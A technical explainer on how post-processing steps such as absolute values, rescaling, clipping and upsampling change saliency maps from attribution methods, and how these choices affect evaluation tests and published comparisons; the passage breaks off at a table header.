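# Post-processing of attribution maps: how absolute values, rescaling and upsampling change what a saliency map shows

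## From raw attribution scores to a picture

An attribution method scores each feature of a neural network's input by its contribution to one output. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and the output is usually the score for a single class, such as "gazelle", before the final layer turns the class scores into probabilities. The attribution scores form an attribution map when laid out as an image. Engineers use these maps to find out whether a classifier relies on the animal or on the grass around it, and researchers test the maps to compare attribution methods.

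Papers seldom show the raw attribution map. Raw scores usually have signs, their units differ between methods, and some methods produce only a coarse grid. Researchers therefore remove the signs, rescale the numbers to a fixed range and enlarge the grid to the size of the image. These operations are called post-processing, and their result, normally a non-negative image, is a saliency map. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) called converting the numbers to colours "surprisingly nuanced" and warned that it can greatly affect the impression a map makes.

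### Five methods and the shape of their output

The simplest method is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. They began with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a weight tells how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives

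gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

where f is the class score and xᵢ is one colour value of one pixel. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 such values, so its gradient is an array of 150,528 signed numbers. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives the plain reading of the sign: where the gradient is positive, a higher colour value would make the class more probable, and where it is negative, less.

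Gradient × input multiplies each of these numbers by the colour value itself:

xᵢ · ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

In a linear model this product is exactly what the pixel adds to the sum, which is the main argument for the method. The output again has one signed number per pixel and channel. Smilkov and colleagues pointed out that a pixel with the value 0 scores 0 whatever its gradient, so if 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball.

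Both methods examine the network at a single point and can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave an example with one variable, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient × input, although moving x from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradients along the straight line from a baseline image x′ (often plain black) to the input, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

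IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient × input is the one-step version with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients also returns a signed number for every pixel and channel.

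Class activation maps (CAMs) start from the other end of the network. A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, grids in which each cell records how strongly one learned pattern is present at one place, and the grids become coarser in later layers. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks in which the class score depends on the last feature maps A₁, A₂, … only through a sum over all positions and one weight wₖ per map. Swapping the order of the two sums gives a grid

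M(u, v) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(u, v)

whose cells add up to the class score, provided the final layer has no constant term. Weights can be negative, and so can cells. The grid measured 14 × 14 in their versions of the networks VGGnet and GoogLeNet. The unmodified GoogLeNet has a 7 × 7 grid, and they blamed its coarseness for poorer localisation.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to networks without that special last layer. Averaged gradients take the place of the weights:

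αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵤᵥ ∂f / ∂Aₖ(u, v)

L(u, v) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(u, v))

Here Z is the number of cells in the grid, and max(0, ·), which sets negative values to zero, is called ReLU. The result is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 for VGG, with no negative values. Selvaraju and colleagues justified the ReLU by saying that they wanted only evidence for the class, and that negative cells probably belong to other categories in the image. When they removed it, the share of ImageNet validation images with a wrong label or a misplaced box rose from 59.65 to 74.98 per cent.

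Grad-CAM therefore removes signs as part of its definition, and the line between method and post-processing is no clearer for other methods. Sarpong and Commey give two formulas for gradient saliency, one with an absolute value and one without. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) gives only the version with the absolute value. FullGrad, a later method, includes rescaling in its definition. Readers cannot always tell from a method's name whether its scores still have signs.

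### The steps after the scores

Pixel-level methods return three scores per pixel, one for each colour channel, which must be combined into a single score to draw a heatmap. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest magnitude among the three. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark built on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, found "no consensus in the literature" on this step and tried ten rules. The choice of rule can change how pixels rank. For example, suppose one pixel has channel scores (3, −1, −2) and another has (1, 1, 1). The plain sum, the only rule that preserves completeness, gives 0 and 3, so the second pixel ranks higher. The largest magnitude gives 3 and 1, and the sum of squares gives 14 and 3, so the first pixel ranks higher under both.

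The next step is to handle the sign. Taking the absolute value |s| keeps each score's magnitude but discards its direction. ReLU keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, so opposing evidence looks the same as no evidence.

Three rescalings are common:

- Min-max normalisation computes (s − min) / (max − min), so the map runs from 0 to 1.
- Max normalisation computes s / max, which leaves zero at zero.
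- Max-absolute normalisation computes s / max|s|. Values stay between −1 and 1, and both zero and the signs survive.

Rescaling discards the units of the attribution scores. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) scaled their maps to the range from −1 to 1. They conceded that this can hide completeness, but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the pictures. An all-zero map cannot be rescaled because the divisor is zero. Some Grad-CAM maps in the CLEVR-XAI benchmark were all zeros and were excluded from the analysis.

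Percentile clipping deals with outliers. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels have gradients far above the average, and capped values at the 99th percentile so that the rest of the map would not come out almost black. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) writes clipping and rescaling as one formula. With P₁ and P₂ as the scores at a lower and an upper percentile, a score s becomes

- 0 if s ≤ P₁
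- (s − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) if s lies between them
- 1 if s ≥ P₂

In that work the percentiles come from a whole set of maps pooled together. The same raw score therefore gets the same value in every image, which percentiles taken from each map separately would not guarantee.

Coarse grids also need to be enlarged. A 14 × 14 grid has one cell for every 256 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, and bilinear upsampling computes the values in between as distance-weighted averages of the four nearest cells. The choice of interpolation can affect the results. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) reports a check that changed only the upsampling, from bilinear to linear. The effect under study shrank by half, and every method then looked less discriminative than the plain gradient, although most of the differences the study examined remained statistically significant.

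Real pipelines apply several such steps in sequence. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025), a study of brain scans, took absolute values, smoothed the maps, scaled them to their 99th percentile and cut off any values above it, in that order.

### Five scores, worked through

Suppose an image has five pixels with attribution scores of −6, −1, 0, 2 and 4. The first pixel is strong evidence against the class, the last is fairly strong evidence for it, and the middle one has no influence.

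| Operation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −6 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Absolute value | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Max | −1.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Max-absolute | −1 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Min-max, then absolute value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Absolute value, then min-max | 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
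| Absolute value, cap at 75th percentile, min-max | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Taking absolute values changes the highest-ranked pixel from the last, which scores 4, to the first, which scores −6. Min-max rescaling of the signed scores keeps their order but maps 0 to 0.6, so on a black-to-white scale the pixel without influence would look brighter than mid-grey. The strongest score, −6, maps to 0 and would appear black.

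The order of the steps matters. Min-max normalisation leaves no negative numbers, so taking the absolute value afterwards changes nothing, and the result is still the signed map, rescaled. Taking the absolute value first gives pixel 1 the value 1 instead of 0. A caption that reads "absolute value and min-max normalisation" doesn't show which order was used.

The order of operations also matters when gradients are averaged. SmoothGrad (Smilkov and colleagues) averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. If a pixel's gradient is 3 in one copy and −3 in another, averaging before taking the absolute value gives 0, while averaging afterwards gives 3. Sarpong and Commey show that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

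Most of the transformations in the table break completeness. The raw scores add up to −1, so if they came from Integrated Gradients, the class score of this image would be 1 lower than that of the baseline. The absolute values add up to 13, the ReLU values to 6 and the min-max values to 2.9. A reader could recover the −1 from the max or max-absolute rows, but only if they knew the divisor.

### What each kind of test can notice

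Researchers score maps with three main kinds of test, and each reads different things from the numbers.

A pixel-removal test deletes pixels in the order the map gives and measures how the network's output changes. In a common version, proposed by Petsiuk and colleagues in 2018, the tester masks regions from highest-scoring to lowest, records the class score after each step and computes the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area counts as better. In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) pointed out that the test uses the map only to sort the regions. They multiplied one map by various constants and passed the results through a softmax, an exponential rescaling that makes the values sum to 1. The resulting maps ranged from diffuse to sharply focused, but all had the same removal score.

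Any strictly increasing rescaling of one image's map preserves the order of its pixels, and therefore the removal score. Min-max normalisation is such a rescaling, and so is max normalisation when the maximum is positive. Taking absolute values is not, so it can change the order. In the five-pixel image, it makes the test start with pixel 1, and if the scores are right, deleting that pixel raises the class score instead of lowering it.

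The scores contain information that their order alone does not. Gomez and colleagues proposed a companion measure, the linear correlation between each region's score and the drop in the class score from masking that region. On bird photographs, Grad-CAM and RISE, a method that perturbs the image, scored almost the same on removal (0.0286 and 0.0279) but differed on the correlation (0.35 and 0.57). Min-max rescaling cannot affect this second measure either, because linear correlation ignores shifts and positive scaling, but clipping or a softmax can.

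Localisation tests measure how much of the map falls on the labelled object. Some draw a box around the largest connected region above a threshold, which Zhou and colleagues set at 20 per cent of the map's maximum and Selvaraju and colleagues at 15 per cent. Others measure the object's share of the mass, which is the sum of the scores on the object divided by the sum over the whole image. Both results can change under rescalings that do not affect a removal test. If the object covers pixels 4 and 5, a threshold of 20 per cent of the maximum selects exactly those two pixels from the raw scores, pixels 2, 3, 4 and 5 after min-max, and pixels 1, 4 and 5 after absolute values. The object's share of the mass is 100 per cent after ReLU, 62 per cent after min-max and 46 per cent after absolute values.

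This arithmetic helps explain the Grad-CAM experiment without the ReLU. A threshold at 15 per cent of a positive maximum already excludes negative cells, so removing the ReLU should hardly matter if the threshold is applied directly to the grid. Since the error rose by 15 points, some step between the grid and the threshold must have let the negative values affect the result. Interpolation would do this near the edges of a region. A rescaling that shifts zero upwards would do it everywhere, and seems the likelier cause of so large an increase.

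Localisation can also be scored using only the ranking of pixels. The rank accuracy in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* takes as many top-ranked pixels as the object has and measures the fraction that lie on it. In that benchmark, Integrated Gradients beat Guided Backprop, a gradient variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, by 0.71 to 0.58 on mass accuracy, but both scored 0.53 on rank accuracy. The ranking of the methods was otherwise much the same under the two measures, but the best way to combine colour channels differed. Summing squares, which exaggerates peaks, worked best for mass accuracy, while taking the largest magnitude worked best for rank accuracy. Because the benchmark reports the score from the best rule for each method and measure, its figures are closer to upper limits than to what a fixed rule would give.

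Spearman's rank correlation compares two maps by the order of their pixel values. It is 1 if the order is the same in both and −1 if it is reversed. Adebayo and colleagues used it, with and without absolute values, in their randomisation test, which replaces a network's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. The two versions can give opposite results. If every sign in the five-pixel map is flipped, giving (6, 1, 0, −2, −4), the signed correlation with the original is −1, while the correlation of the absolute values is 1.

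The table gives the effect of each step on a single image's map, with the other steps held fixed.

| Step | Removal order | Mass on the object | Region above a share of the maximum | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by a positive number | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Min-max, if the minimum is not 0 | unchanged | can change | can change | unchanged |
| Percentile clipping | new ties only | can change | can change | new ties only |
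| ReLU | new ties only | can change | unchanged | new ties only |
| Absolute value, if signs are mixed | can change | can change | can change | can change |
| Bilinear upsampling | can change | can change | can change | can change |

Ties can affect the result of a removal test. After ReLU, all the pixels at zero are tied, so the software's sorting rule determines the order in which they are removed. Upsampling has the opposite effect, giving different scores to pixels within the same grid cell. For example, a pixel halfway between cells with scores of 4 and 0 gets a score of 2, which ranks it above an entire cell with a score of 1 elsewhere in the image. Gomez and colleagues avoid this by masking the whole square of pixels that belongs to a grid cell, which preserves the original grid's order.

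Increasing rescalings are harmless within one image's map, but they can cause problems when maps from different images are compared. Max normalisation gives every map a maximum of 1, however weak the evidence was, so a single threshold for all images no longer separates strong maps from weak ones. In one of their tests, Selvaraju and colleagues rejected a proposed class if the highest value in its map stayed below a cut-off. If they had normalised each map first, every map would have had the same maximum, and the test could not have rejected any class.

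Rescaling maps before adding or subtracting them can change which pixel scores highest. Suppose one layer of a network gives two pixels the scores 8 and 5, and another layer gives them 1 and 3. The raw sums are 9 and 8, so the first pixel scores higher. If each map is divided by its own maximum before adding, the sums are about 1.33 and 1.63, so the second pixel scores higher, even though the division did not change the order within either map. Smilkov and colleagues scaled the maps for two classes in one image to the range from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. The colour of a pixel in such a difference map depends on the extreme values of both maps, wherever in the image they occur.

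## Signed or absolute: gradient maps on digits, photographs and images with planted triggers

Smilkov and colleagues compared gradient maps that kept the sign of each value with maps that showed absolute values, and found that the better choice depended on the images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose strokes are always white, positive gradients marked the pixels that supported the class. On ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps. They judged this by eye and offered only a tentative explanation.

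They explain this with the example of a ball, which a network should recognise whatever its colour. If a dark ball is on a bright background, brightening its pixels makes it blend in, so the score for "ball" falls and the gradients on the ball are negative. For a white ball on a dark background, they are positive. The ball matters just as much in both images, but a map that kept only positive gradients would erase the dark one. The problem doesn't arise in MNIST because every stroke is brighter than its surroundings.

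### What the sign of a gradient means

Suppose a model scores an image that consists of one pixel. The pixel's brightness x runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the class score is

f(x) = 1 − 2x

The gradient is −2 at every brightness, even though a dark pixel with x = 0.1 scores 0.8 and supports the class, while a bright one with x = 0.9 scores −0.8 and counts against it. The minus sign shows only that darkening the pixel would raise the score.

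Integrated Gradients compares the pixel with a baseline, so the sign of its score has a different meaning. When the input is a single pixel, completeness makes that pixel's score f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline.

| Brightness | Class score | Gradient | Integrated Gradients from black | From mid-grey | From white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | −2 | −1.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

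A positive score means that the pixel raises the output compared with the baseline, and a negative score means that it lowers it. The sign is evidence for or against the class only relative to that baseline. Both pixels count against the class when the baseline is black and for it when the baseline is white. A mid-grey baseline gives the answers most people would expect. Its class score is 0, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that most deep networks allow a baseline with an output near zero. Gradient × input gives the same values as the black baseline in this model, so its sign is also relative to black.

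In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the gradient a local attribution and products with the input global attributions. Their example is a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money would earn more in the second investment. But if the investor has put, say, 20,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the contributions are 21,000 and 10,000, and most of the capital comes from the first.

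Ancona and colleagues left absolute gradient maps out of their comparison because the absolute value hides the difference between positive and negative evidence. This is a good reason to keep the signs of Integrated Gradients, but a weaker one for a plain gradient, whose signs do not separate positive from negative evidence.

In a model with several pixels, the sign of one pixel's gradient can also depend on its neighbours. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) gives a small example, a score for a 3 × 3 grid of numbers:

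score = x₅ − (x₁ + x₃ + x₇ + x₉) + x₄x₆ − x₅x₂

The derivative for the centre cell x₅ is 1 − x₂, where x₂ is the cell above it. In the worked example x₂ is 2, so the derivative is −1 and raising the centre lowers the score. If x₂ were 0.5, the derivative would be +0.5 and raising the centre would raise the score. The sign of the ball's derivative depends on its background in the same way.

Averaging gradients along a path does not settle the sign either. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) prove in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that the sign of the averaged gradient in Integrated Gradients, before it is multiplied by the difference from the baseline, depends on how far the path extends. For example, the score f(x) = 1 − 2|x − 0.5| peaks at mid-grey. For a pixel with x = 0.6, the average gradient is −2 on a path from 0.5 and about +1.33 on a path from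 0. Multiplying by the difference from the baseline gives −0.2 and +0.8. Both are correct, since the pixel scores 0.2 lower than mid-grey and 0.8 higher than black, but a reader must know the baseline to interpret either sign.

### Removing the sign inside an average

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) compared SmoothGrad, which averages signed gradients over noisy copies of an image, with two variants. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each gradient before averaging, was the default in the open-source code but does not appear in the SmoothGrad paper. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients instead of their mean. The next table shows all three for pixels with two noisy gradients each.

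| Noisy gradients | SmoothGrad | Absolute value of SmoothGrad | SmoothGrad-Squared | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| +1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −2, −2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The pixel with gradients of +3 and −3 ranks last in the absolute SmoothGrad map and first in the SmoothGrad-Squared map. The mean of a pixel's squared gradients equals their variance plus the square of their mean, so SmoothGrad-Squared equals VarGrad plus the square of SmoothGrad.

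Whether such a pixel deserves a high rank depends on why its gradient changes sign. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that many of these fluctuations are meaningless, and if so, the average should cancel them. But suppose the class score is −15(x − 0.5)² and the pixel sits at the peak, x = 0.5. Noise of +0.1 then gives a gradient of −3, and noise of −0.1 gives +3. Any change to this pixel lowers the score, yet SmoothGrad gives it 0. Mehrpanah and colleagues derive the general rule that when noise is symmetric around the image, the signed average picks up only the odd part of the function, the part that changes in opposite directions on the two sides. Averaging the squared gradients also picks up the even part, because squares can't cancel.

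Hooker and colleagues tested the variants with a benchmark called remove-and-retrain. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and trained a ResNet-50 network from scratch on the altered images, five times for each setting. They retrained because a network can fail on altered images simply for lack of training on similar ones. On ImageNet, replacing 90 per cent of pixels at random cut the original network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, while a retrained network reached 63.53 per cent.

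The table shows the new network's accuracy, in per cent, on photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food-101) with 90 per cent of the pixels replaced. Lower accuracy means a better ranking, because more of the information useful to the network has been removed.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
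| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

SmoothGrad did worse than the single gradient and far worse than chance. Squaring the gradients before averaging them reversed the result. On ImageNet, the remaining accuracy was 66.75 per cent with the gradient and 11.09 per cent with SmoothGrad-Squared, and lower is better on this test.

Hooker and colleagues also squared single gradients without averaging, which ranks pixels in the same order as the absolute value does. This helped every method they tried, but the methods then beat the random ranking only slightly. Dropping the sign therefore accounts for a small part of the gain, and the rest appears only when squaring comes before averaging. VarGrad does about as well as that combination, even though it subtracts the mean gradient.

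Some of the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may come from removing compact regions rather than from better estimates of each pixel's importance. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a retrained network can probably make up for scattered holes much more easily than for a missing object. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Guided AbsoluteGrad*, object to the retraining itself, because its outcome also depends on training choices unrelated to the map.

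The gain is smaller without retraining. When Mehrpanah and colleagues ran a pixel-removal test on ImageNet, squaring improved SmoothGrad's score from 0.179 to 0.157 and Integrated Gradients' from 0.204 to 0.187. For the signed versions, they had to choose which end of the ranking to treat as most important, and based on their formulas they started with the most negative values.

In one retraining test, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) multiplied each gradient by the sign of the pixel's value, which can be negative when a network centres its inputs on the average colour. For standard ResNet-18 networks, ranking pixels by this product worked better than ranking them by absolute gradient when the test used fewer than half of the pixels. The multiplication turns a direction of change into evidence relative to a baseline of zero, much as gradient × input does. The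 result therefore fits the one-pixel model, in which signs can help once they refer to a baseline.

### The colour that replaces a pixel

No test can really delete a pixel. It has to put another colour r in its place, and in a linear model with gradient g the class score then drops by

g · (x − r)

If r is black, x − r is never negative, so only pixels with positive gradients can lower the score. If r is white, only pixels with negative gradients can. If r is the average colour, x − r may have either sign, so the sign of g alone doesn't determine whether the score will fall. In that case, the absolute value is a reasonable guess.

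Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, used this to argue for keeping the sign. They split each gradient map into a positive map and a negative map, replaced the pixels of the positive map with black and those of the negative map with white, and measured how often the network kept its original prediction. They tested six combinations of network and dataset, using small photographs from CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

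The separate maps beat the absolute map in all six combinations, for both colours. With black, the area under the curve fell from 0.23 to 0.11 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.49 to 0.37 for a pre-trained ConvNeXt on the ImageNet subset. With white, it fell from 0.22 to 0.12 and from 0.46 to 0.37 for the same two networks. Llorente and colleagues also tried a stricter positive map, which keeps a pixel only if brightening it would help the predicted class more than any other class. It never beat the simple positive map in the black test.

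These results confirm that a gradient's sign predicts the effect of a particular change. They don't show that positive pixels matter more than negative ones, since the negative maps did just as well when pixels were replaced with white. A test that always replaces pixels with black will favour positive gradients simply because of that choice.

Huang and Liu compared positive, negative and absolute values for five methods: SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop, Integrated Gradients and two of its variants. They used ImageNet photographs and pictures of skin lesions and places, and averaged the change over the methods. Besides deletion, they ran an insertion test, which adds pixels in the map's order and counts a larger area as better. On ImageNet, absolute values improved insertion by 11 per cent but worsened deletion by 5 per cent, while positive values alone improved insertion by 5 per cent and deletion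 by 6 per cent. The pattern was similar for places, but on skin lesions no score changed by more than 4 per cent. Maps made only of negative values lost just 2 per cent on insertion in all three datasets, so the negative values must carry a good deal of information about where the object is.

Absolute values gave a much larger gain on Huang and Liu's own measure, doubling the score on ImageNet. To compute this score, they show the model only the top-ranked pixels and multiply the class probability by those pixels' share of the map's total value. They attribute the gain to magnitude, but the rescaling offers a simpler explanation. The measure takes maps with values from 0 to 1, and min-max normalisation of a signed map gives every unimportant pixel a sizeable value. If this explains the gain, any step that leaves unimportant pixels at zero should also raise the score. Maps of negative values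 alone did score 34 per cent higher, although they did slightly worse on both insertion and deletion.

### Planted triggers

All these tests infer a pixel's importance from what happens when a colour changes. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) instead built a benchmark, BackX, in which the important pixels are known in advance. They use a technique from computer security, adding a pattern called a trigger to some of the training images and relabelling those images as one target class. The trained network then assigns almost any image with the trigger to that class. On ImageNet it did so for 99.8 per cent of test images with a half-transparent trigger, while its accuracy on clean images fell only from 72.4 to 71.7 per cent.

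An attribution method then explains the target-class output for an image with the trigger. Yang and colleagues take the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the trigger covers, and replace them with the same pixels from the clean image, which keeps the repaired image close to the training data. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of repaired images that the network still assigns to the target class (lower is better), and trigger recall, which is the share of the trigger's pixels that the method found (higher is better).

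One study compared absolute and original values for nine attribution methods on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. It plots the score differences and describes their directions, but doesn't give the numbers.

| Family | Methods | Effect of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Grad-CAM | better on all three datasets |
| Integration | Integrated Gradients, IG-Uniform, AGI, LPI | less needed as the images' mean pixel value falls |
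| CAM | Grad-CAM, FullGrad | Grad-CAM stable, FullGrad different from dataset to dataset |

IG-Uniform, AGI and LPI are variants of Integrated Gradients that change its baseline or path. Guided Grad-CAM combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level gradient map. Yang and colleagues had to remove Grad-CAM's final ReLU to have any negative values to compare.

The gain for gradients is what we would expect from the ball example. A half-transparent trigger brightens some pixels and darkens others, depending on the image underneath. Where darkening a pixel pushes the network towards the target class, the gradient is negative, so a signed ranking puts that pixel at the bottom.

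Yang and colleagues attribute the effect of mean pixel value to the image's distance from the baseline. A dark image is close to a baseline of zeros, so unwanted gradient fluctuations accumulate less along the path between them. The effect may also arise partly because the benchmark compares each pixel with its clean version, while Integrated Gradients with a black baseline compares it with black. Suppose the clean pixel is 0.8, the trigger lowers it to 0.6, and the model is linear with a weight of −5. The trigger then adds −5 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 1 to the target score, but Integrated Gradients gives the pixel −5 × 0.6 = −3. The absolute value, 3, has the correct sign. On a dark image the trigger mostly brightens pixels, so both comparisons have the same sign and the signed values work. The trend itself is tentative because it rests on only three datasets, which also differ in image size and number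 of classes.

For the rest of the benchmark, Yang and colleagues used absolute values for the gradient methods and original values for the other two families. They kept the signs of the integration methods to preserve properties such as completeness, even though absolute values could score higher on brighter datasets. In the main comparison, gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration methods on GTSRB. Both results therefore compare absolute maps with signed ones.

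Planted triggers also differ from ordinary objects. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) found that two of the four kinds of trigger it examined decide the output almost regardless of the rest of the image, while the effect of the other two changes with the context. It warns that benchmarks built on the simplest type, a fixed stamp, test only features that work without context. The fixed trigger in BackX is probably closer to that type, but an animal in a photograph is not, so the benchmark's results for gradients are good evidence about small planted patterns and weaker evidence about natural images.

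### Later tests on heart signals and language models

*Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) explained networks that read heart recordings, either as the standard 12-lead signal or as a three-dimensional reconstruction called CineECG. It compared absolute, positive and scaled attributions by their Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap between regions. Absolute values scored best for the standard signal. Scaled values were clearly best for 12-lead attributions mapped onto CineECG, and several options scored about the same for attributions computed directly on CineECG.

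The choice also changed which method had the highest overlap. On the standard signal, Integrated Gradients ranked first with absolute values, but Gradient SHAP, a related method, overtook it with positive or scaled values.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested the size and sign of attributions separately, on 116 features inside a language model. It compared each feature's attribution with the effect of steering, which means changing the feature directly and observing the output. In the linear version of the experiment, SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave the same result. The size of the attribution predicted the size of the effect (correlation 0.256), but its sign did not predict the direction (−0.054). The linear model's weights did predict the direction (0.410).

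The one-pixel model suggests that the sign of Integrated Gradients may still be informative despite this result, because steering and attribution measure different things. Steering tests the effect of increasing a feature, which in a linear model is determined by the weight, and the weight is also the gradient. An attribution compares the feature's current value with a baseline, so it has the opposite sign to the weight whenever the feature is below the baseline.

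## Integrated Gradients on randomised networks: how absolute values changed the result

In 2018, two groups at Google disagreed about whether Integrated Gradients depends on what a network has learned. One group replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, compared the absolute values of the maps from before and after, and found them much the same. The other group repeated the test but kept the signs, and found no correlation between the maps.

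A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map of its output can't explain how a trained network recognises one. If a method produces nearly the same map for both networks, the map's appearance must come from something other than training, such as the image itself or the network's architecture.

### The first claim

In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised networks in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the layers in turn, from the output layer down to the first, and computed a new map after each step. Each layer stayed random, so by the end the whole network was random. In independent randomisation, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

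They used Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and two networks with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, one convolutional and one fully connected. For each dataset, they explained 200 images and averaged the Spearman rank correlation between the original map and the new one. They chose a rank correlation because they thought the main use of an explanation was to rank the parts of the input.

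On Inception v3, the maps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM did not change. For the gradient and Integrated Gradients, the correlation fell at first and then held steady as more layers were randomised. The workshop paper concluded that explanations from random networks are "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those from trained ones.

The paper proposed that the similarity came from the network's architecture. Even with random weights, a convolutional network responds to simple structure in an image, such as edges. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, a linear classifier using features from a random convolutional network had an error rate of only 2 per cent on MNIST. For Integrated Gradients, however, much of the similarity came from how the maps were compared rather than from the maps themselves.

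### Black pixels and shared zeros

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients, repeated the cascading test on their method in *A Note About*, a reply named after the paper it answers. They used a convolutional network, 50 randomly chosen MNIST digits and a black baseline.

A black pixel does not differ from a black baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives it a score of exactly 0, whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so about 600 of the 784 scores are 0 in both of any two maps of the same digit.

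A small example shows how these zeros affect a rank correlation. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black and therefore scored zero. A trained network gives the two white pixels scores of 2 and −1, and a random network gives them −1 and 2. With the signs kept, the eight zeros sit in the middle of both rankings, the two white pixels swap places, and the Spearman correlation is −1. After absolute values, the scores are (2, 1) and (1, 2). The two white pixels still swap places, but the zeros are now at the bottom of both rankings, so the correlation rises to 0.98.

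The same effect has a simple formula for large maps. Suppose a share p of the pixels is zero in both maps, and all other scores are positive and unrelated. The Spearman correlation is then

ρ = 3p / (1 + p + p²)

The correlation between the two maps is 0 when they share no zeros, 0.86 when half the pixels are shared zeros and 0.98 when 80 per cent are. This agrees with a simulation by Sundararajan and Taly, in which two random positive vectors had a correlation above 0.8 when half their entries were shared zeros. These high correlations arise only because both maps have zeros in the same places.

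Keeping the signs removes the problem if positive and negative scores are balanced, because the zeros then have the same average rank as the other pixels. It doesn't help with one-sided maps. If every non-zero score is positive, the signed and absolute maps are identical.

The table gives the correlation between Integrated Gradients maps of trained and randomised networks on MNIST, followed by a simulation without any network.

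| Maps compared | Pixels included | Spearman correlation |
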